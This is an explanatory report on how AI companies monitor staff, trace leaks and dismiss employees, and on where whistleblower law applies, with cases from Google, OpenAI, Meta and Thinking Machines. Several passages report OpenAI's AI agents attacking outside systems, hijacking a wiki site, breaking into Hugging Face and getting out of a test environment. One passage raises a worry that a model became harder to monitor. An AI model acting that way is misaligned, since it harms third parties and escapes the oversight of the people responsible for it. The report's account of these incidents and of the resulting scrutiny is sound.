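# Employee monitoring, leak investigations and whistleblower protection at AI companies

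## AI companies' secrets and the staff who can reveal them

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold information that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want, so they limit who can see it, record what staff do on work computers and investigate leaks. Some have dismissed employees for sharing information with outsiders. But employees are often the only people who can warn a regulator or the public that a model is dangerous or that the company has kept quiet about a problem. Monitoring and investigations that catch people stealing secrets can also identify whistleblowers, and much of the law in this area is meant to distinguish between the two.

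### What the companies keep secret

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the files containing them has the model. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the US research organisation RAND called them an AI company's "crown jewels". A thief gets the product of all the spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and can then abuse the model almost without restraint. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses its service, but it cannot recover a stolen copy or stop someone from running it on their own machines. The potential harm depends on what the model can do. For models with strong hacking or biological skills, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists faster cyberattacks and new pandemics as possible results. The same essay puts the companies' present security at about the third of RAND's five levels, which should disrupt insiders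 and criminal gangs but not attackers with greater resources.

Training methods are harder to value than model weights and much harder to protect. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times the computing power (2 to the power of 12/8) to get the same performance. A thief can use a stolen method in every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, though it is ready to run. Using the method takes chips, data and engineers, which many thieves would lack, but they could sell it to someone who has them.

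Some of these methods can be explained in a few sentences. Experts at the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They rated such human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know the whole of anything. They say the stricter versions reduce productivity. An employee who sees only one compartment is probably also less likely to notice a danger that shows up across several.

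Companies also guard what their unreleased models can do. In March 2026, documents leaked in which Anthropic described a coming model, Mythos, as its most capable yet and warned of "unprecedented" cyber risks (Curry, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*, 2026). Such a leak tells competitors what is coming. The next month, a group of users reportedly gained access to the model itself by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). That would be more worrying, because people whom Anthropic had not approved could use a system the company had described as a cyber risk.

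Publicity about a safety incident most obviously hurts the company. In the autumn of 2026, after a run of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside systems, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). A company has an obvious motive to avoid such attention, but it may also have a respectable one, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a server can serve as instructions for the next attacker.

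Like other technology companies, AI companies keep customer data and business plans secret. People type medical histories, legal problems and their employers' source code into chatbots, and a leak of those records mainly harms the people who typed them. Leaked plans mostly help competitors, who can match a product or a price before it appears.

### The Ding case

One theft from an AI developer has gone through a full criminal trial. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres, where it trains large AI models, and the job gave him authorised access to confidential designs. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), in May 2022 he began copying material from internal files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account.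 Google logged employees' file transfers and used data-loss prevention software, which detects or blocks confidential material leaving company systems. Copying the material into Notes first helped him avoid immediate detection, and he continued for almost a year.

The government counted 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Google was counting on some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

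Less than a month after Ding's first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, was emailing him about an offer to become its chief technology officer. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. A document he circulated to Zhisuan's chat group mentioned the team's experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

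Google did not notice Ding's uploads until December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work at Google, and signed an affidavit that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the roughly 1,000 files he had already taken. Later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Investigators also watched footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China.

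A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria had said at an earlier hearing that the timing was a problem, because Ding finished copying in the spring of 2023 and the evidence that he meant to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that September and October.

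The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding was also fined. Miller reports the amount as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

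The case may be limited evidence of the danger from insiders. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The charges concerned chips and data-centre software, not model weights. The sentence was a small fraction of the ten years allowed for each theft count.

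The security case for monitoring staff still holds, and the judge strengthened it in one respect. He thought the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet the engineer used a notes application to take some 14,000 pages from Google, one of the best-equipped technology companies in the world. The relevant network records went back nineteen months by the time anyone there connected them. His confidentiality agreement, security training and signed affidavit did not stop him. A careful thief with state backing would presumably do better, and might take model weights, so a company that knows this and does not monitor its staff is relying on luck to prevent such a theft.

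### The case for disclosure

Staff at a frontier developer see test results before anyone outside does. They know which tests the company ran and which it skipped, how the model misbehaved, and whether managers acted on the findings. They also hear of accidents first. Outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to publish, and the company decides when to publish it.

OpenAI's record in 2026 gives the argument some support. Its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but didn't disclose it before independent researchers did. Around the start of October, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". It has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. Nolan concludes that, for now, the companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

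Outsiders did uncover the wiki episode, but they could do so because the agents had left traces on somebody else's website. A worrying test result, or an incident confined to the company's own network, leaves no traces for outsiders to find.

Companies can also invite outside inspection. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group. They had six days, and critics complained that METR got too little time and access. Such inspections still depend on employees, because an outside evaluator needs someone inside the company to explain what the records mean and, ideally, to mention records it has not asked for. The OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak says he was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation. OpenAI has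 since dismissed him and two colleagues for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

None of this requires revealing every secret. A regulator can judge whether a company hid an accident without receiving the model's weights or training recipe. The harder cases are those where the evidence of a danger is itself confidential, such as an internal test report or a diagram of the system that failed.

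### Leaks, whistleblowers and at-will employment

Leaking here means passing confidential company information to anyone the company has not authorised to receive it, whatever the motive. It includes boasting to a friend, tipping off a journalist and selling to a competitor, and many warnings also count. Theft and leaking overlap, but a person can steal information without leaking it, as Ding did if his lawyer was right that the files never went to anyone else.

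A whistleblower is a person inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids punishment, and not every whistleblower's report is one. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it concerns, what the reporter believes and who receives it. The last condition is easy to overlook. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, whose comments Nolan reprints, says that California law generally protects a whistleblower who goes to the government, law enforcement or someone within the company, but not one who goes to the press or a private organisation. On that reading, an engineer who emailed the same memo to the state attorney general and to a newspaper could be protected only for the email to the attorney general.

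Retaliation is dismissal or other harm that an employer imposes because of a protected disclosure. The employer's reason matters a great deal in the United States, where most employment is at will, meaning that either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none. Montana is the one state that departs from this as the general rule, and in much of Europe an employer needs a valid ground for dismissal. A contract or statute can limit this freedom. For example, federal law forbids dismissing someone because of their race or sex, and whistleblower laws forbid dismissing someone because of a protected disclosure.

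An employer may do anything that no law or contract forbids. A company that dismisses a researcher for emailing an internal slide to a friend at a university, for example, does not have to show that the slide was valuable, that its rule was sensible or that the researcher meant any harm. If the researcher sues for retaliation, the fairness of the dismissal hardly matters. The case depends on whether the email was a protected disclosure and, if it was, whether that was the real reason for the dismissal.

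### The same entry in the log

A security team starts with much less evidence than a court would have. It has a log entry showing that a user opened certain documents, copied them, and uploaded the copies to a private account. A thief, an employee about to send the files to a newspaper, and an employee collecting documents for a report to a regulator would all produce the same entry. The last has reason to copy the files before reporting, because the regulator will want evidence and the company may shut off access as soon as it hears of the complaint. The three cases differ in who will receive the files and why, and at the moment of copying only the employee may know that.

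Ding, who had a secret company in Shanghai, said he had wanted the files as evidence of his work. An honest employee documenting a safety problem might give an investigator almost the same answer. Other evidence exposed Ding, first from the investor conference in Beijing and then from footage of the borrowed badge. An honest employee has no equivalent evidence to prove their innocence, and may have good reason not to tell the company's investigator what the files are for.

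## How monitoring software and leak investigations identify a source

Log entries like that one come from several systems, which record different things and are prone to different errors. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*, an undated job advertisement, lists three kinds of log that the new employee would analyse: those from data-loss prevention software, those from software that scores how unusual each person's behaviour is, and those from a central store that gathers security records from many systems so that they can be searched together. The investigator would also interview employees and use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to speed up the analysis. Security staff call this field insider risk or insider threat, meaning the risk that someone with authorised access harms the organisation.

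### Data-loss prevention

Data-loss prevention software can check email attachments, uploads to websites and copies to USB drives. It may recognise confidential material by its label. An author or a default setting tags a document "confidential", and the software blocks or reports any attempt to send the file outside the company. This method misses secret documents that were never tagged, and if a company tags everything by default, a routine staff schedule sets off the same alert as a chip design.

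Pattern matching looks for text of a certain form, such as a 16-digit card number, a password key or the name of a secret project. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, so the software can rule out about nine in ten random 16-digit strings, but the rest still pass as card numbers. Project names can produce even more false matches. OpenAI's code name for its o1 model was "Strawberry", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, and a rule that searched for that word would presumably also have flagged messages about the fruit.

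Document fingerprinting is more selective. The software cuts a protected document into short, overlapping runs of words and turns each run into a number. It does the same to outgoing text and counts how many numbers match. Three paragraphs from a 40-page report can therefore set off an alert even if the file has been renamed. Because the software detects only shared wording, it will also match two contracts that contain the same standard clauses and will miss a secret that someone has paraphrased.

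An analyst can conclude from a match that confidential-looking material went from a certain account to a certain address, but not whether the sender had permission. The software also misses some transfers, as Google's did with Ding's uploads.

### Device monitoring and management

Management software lets a company set up an employee's laptop, choose which programs can run on it, and lock or erase it remotely. Monitoring software records laptop activity, such as which programs start, which files open and which websites the user visits. The more intrusive products also record keystrokes and take screenshots.

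In a May 2025 report on protecting its model weights, Anthropic described managed laptops that run only approved programs, along with software that detects and responds to attacks. It presented these measures mainly as a defence against malicious software, but a record detailed enough to show a hacker operating an employee's laptop will usually also show a lot about what the employee did on it.

Monitoring records tie an action to a machine and an account, and an investigator has to infer who the person was. Someone else may have been at the keyboard, and a backup program can open thousands of files while the laptop's owner is asleep. Records can also wrongly show that a person was present, as when a colleague used Ding's badge at Google's office on days Ding spent in China.

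### Access logs and scores for unusual behaviour

Document and messaging systems keep permission lists, which show who could have opened a file, and access logs, which show which accounts did. The two are easy to confuse, but at a company that shares documents freely, a permission list may include thousands of people and an access log a few dozen. A logged opening doesn't prove that anyone read the file, and some systems log automatic previews as openings. Neither record shows who saw the document on a screen in a meeting or heard about it in conversation.

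Anthropic keeps a stricter record for model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. The company has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, which would give the security team a fair chance to notice. The same limit would barely slow the leak of a 50-kilobyte memo, which would take a twentieth of a second to copy.

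This suggests that the measures best suited to stopping the theft of weights have little to do with catching leakers and don't require reading anyone's messages. These measures have limits, though. Anthropic said its security standard at the time was meant to stop "basic insiders" but not sophisticated ones.

Behaviour scores are supposed to catch what fixed rules miss. The software learns what is normal for each employee, and often for people in similar jobs, and scores departures from it. The score might rise if an employee opens 400 documents in a day, logs in at three in the morning or uses a file-sharing site for the first time. The method assumes that unusual behaviour is more likely to be harmful.

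An employee flagged by monitoring software may be more likely than others to be the leaker but still very unlikely to be the leaker. Suppose, using invented rates, that a company of 3,000 has one leaker, and that its software flags 90% of leakers and 2% of everyone else. The software will flag about 60 innocent people, so the chance that any one flagged employee is the leaker is about 1.5%. Many of the 60 will have changed teams, have a deadline or be about to resign. An employee gathering evidence of a safety problem may well be among them, since searching through unfamiliar documents is the kind of behavior the software flags.

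### Individually marked copies

A company can also give each recipient a slightly different version of a document. One copy might have "big" where another has "large", or the spacing between two lines might differ slightly. With two options at each of *n* places, the company can make 2ⁿ different copies, so six places (64 copies) are enough for 45 recipients and twelve (4,096 copies) are enough for 3,000. If a newspaper prints the passage, investigators can check which options appear in it and look up who received that copy.

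A match to one recipient's copy is stronger evidence than an access log, but it shows only which copy leaked. The recipient may have forwarded the document or left it open on a desk. An article that reports only the substance can't be traced to a copy this way. A worse error can occur if a reporter mixes wording from two people's copies, because the result can match the copy of a third person who had nothing to do with the leak. If the wording varies in six places, there are 64 possible combinations, and with 45 in use, a random combination would match some recipient's copy about 70% of the time. Varying twelve places gives 4,096 combinations and reduces the figure to about 1%.

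### From the article to the access list

When monitoring software flags an employee's action, the security team checks whether anything has leaked. After a leak to the press, investigators work backwards from the published article. They first break it into separate facts and set aside those that were public or that a reporter could have guessed. For each fact that is left, they look for the documents and conversations that contained it, and rule out any that date from after the article was published. They then list the people who had access to each remaining document or conversation.

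OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to find the documents behind a leak, a task that used to require a lot of searching by hand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which retells a February 2026 report by the technology publication The Information, the security team enters the text of a news article into the system, which has access to internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The system identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

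The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way or how the tool differs from ordinary ChatGPT. The Decoder suggests the tool may be based on an internal AI agent whose design OpenAI's engineers had recently presented. Employees can ask that agent questions in plain language, and it draws on Slack messages and Google Docs.

If the report is right, the tool has an advantage over fingerprints, because a language model can match a sentence in an article with a message that makes the same point in other words. It will also make mistakes that fingerprints do not. For example, it could put a channel on the list because colleagues there, who were only speculating about a decision, wrote something very similar to what the newspaper printed. The larger change is probably that a company can run an automated search on every article, whereas it would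 have kept searches for the worst leaks when each one took several people a week.

Some of those articles will contain safety warnings. AIWI, a group that supports insiders who raise concerns about AI, tracked 30 cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026. Its *Anonymous Sources* reports that 16 of them related to AI safety and that in most cases the concern became public through the press. AIWI chose the cases, so they don't show how common safety warnings are among all leaks, but they do show that a tool for tracing the sources of news stories will sometimes be used to trace whistleblowers.

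### What the overlap between lists can show

Imagine a firm with 3,000 employees and an article that contains three of its secrets. The first was known to 800 employees, the second to 120 and the third to 45. If knowing one secret made a person no more likely to know another, the chance that a randomly chosen employee knew all three would be

800/3,000 × 120/3,000 × 45/3,000 = 0.00016.

Multiplying by 3,000 employees gives 0.48, the number of employees the firm should expect to have known everything in the article by chance alone. An investigator who believed this estimate and found exactly one such person might think the case was nearly solved.

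But the assumption is badly wrong for almost any real company, because teams share access. The 45 people who knew the third secret probably worked on the same project, and most of them would have learned the other two through that work. As many as 30 people might have known all three secrets. If one of those 30 is the source and the investigators know nothing else, each of them has a 1 in 30 chance, or about 3%, of being the source.

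Even that assumes the source is on the list. Reporters often combine what several people tell them, and AIWI's cases involved anywhere from one insider to a group of more than 30. If three employees each passed on one secret, perhaps none of them knew all three.

Investigators therefore look for other evidence to narrow the list. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, an undated advertisement for a job protecting unreleased products and hardware, describes the kinds of evidence they can use. The job includes investigating suspected leaks by connecting device logs, door records, shipping data and communications metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when. OpenAI offered up to $425,000 a year plus equity.

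More evidence helps a great deal if it is independent of what the investigators already have. Take the 30 people again, and the invented software that flags 90% of leakers and 2% of everyone else. If it has flagged one particular person on the list, the chance that this person is the source is

(1/30 × 0.9) / (1/30 × 0.9 + 29/30 × 0.02) ≈ 0.61,

or 61%, up from 3%. Now suppose that the leak happened in the week before a product launch, when the whole team was working late and downloading files, so that the software was flagging 20% of its innocent members. The same flag against the same person then gives only about 13%. An investigator who uses the company-wide error rate for a team in an unusual week will be far too confident, and it is not obvious from the flag itself that anything is wrong.

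### The interview and the decision

Investigators can learn some things from interviews that logs don't record, such as why someone opened a file, whether they showed it to anyone and whether they know the reporter. They can also compare the answers with records that the employee has not seen. Interviews work best on someone who lies about something the company has recorded, and they work poorly on nervous people. They also put an employee who has been talking to a lawyer or a regulator in a bad position, because answering fully reveals the contact and refusing to answer looks like guilt.

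The Anthropic and OpenAI advertisements describe investigators who work closely with the legal and human-resources departments, which would normally have a say in what happens next. The company may dismiss the employee, give a warning, restrict access to the project or drop the matter. It does not need the certainty a criminal court would require. It could act against an at-will employee on the 61% in the example above, or even on the 13%. But if the disclosure was protected, the company may have no lawful way to punish the employee, even if the investigation identified the right person.

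### Tighter security at OpenAI

Access lists are shorter when a company lets fewer people into each project, as OpenAI has reportedly been doing. In July 2025 the Financial Times described new restrictions there, citing several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Employees could work only on projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder. During o1's development, team members could discuss the model in shared offices only with others who had clearance for it.

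OpenAI vetted its staff more closely and kept some of its technology on offline computers. Employees had to scan a fingerprint to enter certain rooms, and Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025) adds that every connection to an outside network needed explicit approval. In December 2025 the company said it had a dedicated insider-risk programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*.

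The changes reportedly began or sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Suspected distillation is a weak reason to monitor staff more closely, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers without an insider's help. The restrictions make more sense as protection for weights and training methods.

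Tenting makes leaks easier to trace, whatever the motive for it. If the firm in the worked example had limited its third secret to 12 people, at most 12 people could have known all three. Tenting also makes whistleblowers easier to identify, since an employee who tells a regulator or a reporter about a danger in a tented project is one of very few people who could have known about it.

### What the systems collect by accident

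A Meta system that was not meant to catch leakers is the clearest public example of how much monitoring software can pick up unintentionally. In April 2026 the company began installing software on its US employees' computers for what it called the Model Capability Initiative. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents to use a computer as people do, including choosing from drop-down menus.

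Employees quickly asked what would happen to their medical and financial information, because Meta had approved Gmail as a program the software could observe. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email on a work computer, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. He also told staff they could not opt out on a company laptop. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews. It did not run the programme in Europe, where Platformer says privacy law and worker protections prevent this sort of tracking.

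More than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against Meta's programme by early June. Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that the company then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. Meta had promised that the data was "not used for any other purpose", but the trouble that followed was over access to the data, which the promise did not cover.

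On 22 June Meta halted the programme while it investigated how sensitive employee data had become readable by anyone at the company. A Meta engineer had discovered the problem. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that it would be optional if it came back (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data*). The company had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained any models on them.

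A recorder of this kind captures both routine and confidential emails before it can distinguish between them. If an employee writes to a lawyer in Gmail, it can record the message as they type, including anything they delete before sending. It would also capture a complaint to a regulator or a note to a doctor. A filter may remove some of this later, but only if it identifies the message as confidential, and a letter to a lawyer about a failed safety test may look very much like ordinary work.

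When an employee attaches an internal test report to a regulator's complaint form, data-loss prevention software may detect a confidential document going to an outside address and raise an alert. Some products save the matching passage for an analyst to review, who then reads part of the complaint. Records without any content can also be revealing. A list of web addresses may include a cancer clinic or a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and the time of the visit may be enough for an investigator to connect it with a later article.

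A search of everyone's messages goes further, because it can reach conversations that set off no alert at the time. If OpenAI's tool has the access that The Information described, then whenever the security team gives it an article, it could search messages in which an employee told a manager about an illness on Slack or asked the company's lawyers whether a practice was legal. It could also search messages that help identify someone who used an internal reporting channel anonymously. The law restricts some of this monitoring, but employees usually cannot see what the company has collected or who has looked at it.

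## What AI companies have treated as a leak: dismissals from 2024 to 2026

After investigators correctly identify who shared a document, the company must still decide whether sharing it was a leak. Staff at frontier developers often talk to outsiders, for example by sending drafts to friends at universities or answering evaluators' questions, and their employers usually approve or don't notice. A few dismissals show what companies have treated as a leak, but the evidence is limited because employers seldom publish the details and dismissed employees have a reason to tell the story in their own favor.

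### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, 2024

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one unnamed person, but could not say what either man had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety.

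The timing made people suspicious because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, five months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* put the dismissals in the context of that power struggle.

Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Aschenbrenner, who described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, welcomed the details but cautioned that this was what happened "at least according to Leopold". Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need, removed a reference to a planned computing cluster, and sent the document to three outside researchers for comments. When he asked what was confidential in the version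 he sent, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was hardly a secret, because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team four years to solve its problem.

He also described an earlier memo in which he argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important methods. After a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. But an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

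Nobody seems to dispute that he shared the document, and doing so probably broke a rule. Confidentiality agreements in the industry usually cover any unpublished business information, which would include a line about internal planning. His better argument is that OpenAI's researchers sent safety ideas to outsiders for comment all the time. If that is true, OpenAI enforced a rule it usually ignored against a man who had recently annoyed his managers. Testing this would require knowing whether other researchers had shared similar documents and kept their jobs, which only OpenAI could easily find out.

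By Aschenbrenner's account, a company lawyer first questioned him about his views on security, his loyalty to the company and what he had done during the attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI then searched his messages and documents and found the sharing. In this account, OpenAI started with a person and looked for a leak, reversing the usual order of a leak investigation. In a workplace where people often send drafts to outsiders, such a search would probably turn up something against many of them, so the choice of whose files to read would largely decide who gets dismissed.

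### Meta, 2025

The largest known set of dismissals was at Meta, and it has the fewest public details. The Verge reported in February 2025 that Meta had dismissed roughly 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company. A Meta spokesman confirmed the number and said he expected more dismissals. A few weeks earlier, reporters had obtained the contents of a staff meeting at which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that everything he said leaked.

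Meta dismissed about 20 of its roughly 74,000 employees. It did not name them or describe the leaked material. The dismissed employees may have had nothing to do with AI, and the announcement does not show whether any of them had raised a concern about safety or anything else.

The spokesman said Meta tells new employees, and reminds them from time to time, that leaking internal information breaks its policy whatever the intent. Such a rule is easy to apply because investigators only have to show that the information went out. It also treats an employee who sends a reporter proof that a product harms children the same as one who sends a picture of an unreleased headset. The employee's reasons can affect how severely the company reacts, but the disclosure still counts as a leak under the rule.

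### Zoph and Thinking Machines, 2026

In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, dismissed Barret Zoph, one of its co-founders. OpenAI announced that it was hiring him and two colleagues. Murati told her staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a Core Memory report cited by Fortune (2026). People close to Thinking Machines told Wired that Zoph had allegedly shared confidential information with the startup's rivals, according to Gizmodo.

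OpenAI gave a different account. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, wrote in a memo to staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati dismissed him two days later. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him.

Both versions could be partly true. Simo said the hiring had been under way for several weeks, so Zoph was apparently in contact with a competitor while he still helped to run Thinking Machines. A senior researcher would find it hard to discuss a job for that long without saying something about his work, and a suspicious employer could call that a leak. An employer that has just lost a co-founder also has a reason to make his departure look bad. Nobody has published evidence that he passed anything on, and the allegation remains unproven.

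### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's next dispute over sharing information involved outside safety groups and grew out of the Hugging Face break-in. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August 2026. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter about new reporting that the company may have limited the independent audit and that the agents' operation was broader than it had acknowledged. Three days later Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

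On 1 October, less than three weeks after that promise, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisation.

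The detail about infrastructure would matter a great deal if confirmed. An evaluator investigating how agents got out of a test environment would want to know how OpenAI's systems connect to each other and to the internet, but the same description would help an attacker get in. An honest researcher could therefore have a good reason to share it, even if a security team had good reason to be alarmed. But Bloomberg's report does not establish who shared the information or whether it went to METR.

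Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in public on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Each also posted a short explanation on X. They describe three quite different events.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang's accounts

Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, says that the company's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI gave him this reason orally and not in writing.

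In the letter, he and his colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood. They don't say that everything he told METR was on an approved list, and if the rules were changing from week to week, there may not have been one.

Balesni had also helped with the Hugging Face investigation, but his own account is mostly about his effort to get several companies to commit to preserving what safety researchers call "monitorability". This is how well people can catch harmful plans by reading the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. The effort required a lot of contact with outsiders, and Balesni says he coordinated with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive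 details from materials before sharing them. He wrote on X that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

His account confirms that materials left the company, so the disagreement must be about whether he had permission and whether he removed enough. Aschenbrenner gave a similar account in 2024. He said that he had checked his document for anything sensitive and taken something out, and that OpenAI still found a line it considered confidential.

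Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email belonging to an OpenAI executive, and her account involves no outsider. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and the executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. She says she told the executive within minutes of opening the email and asked IT again to end the access.

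If her account is accurate and complete, OpenAI dismissed her for seeing something, and nothing leaked in the ordinary sense. This fits poorly with the first reports, which said all three had shared information with a safety group. It fits better with the company's statement to the Wall Street Journal, which mentioned policies on "accessing" as well as handling sensitive information. OpenAI should be able to check her account easily, because her requests to IT and her message to the executive would normally still exist, with timestamps.

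All three also deny being the source of a separate leak to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the worry that it made the model harder to monitor. They say they do not know who the source was, and that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This argument about motive is plausible, because companies negotiating in confidence would not welcome the publicity, but a guilty person could also make it. The three also mention rumours about a "shared board-level memo", an accusation that they say OpenAI never put to them. If OpenAI did count it against them, it did so without hearing their answer.

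### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's first public explanation was that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, the day after the letter, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026), the company added that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published".

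That last phrase is the most important thing OpenAI has said about the case, because it means the letter leaves something out, but it is impossible to assess. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but did not say what they were or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Between 1 and 9 October, OpenAI described the misconduct in more serious terms but was no more specific about it.

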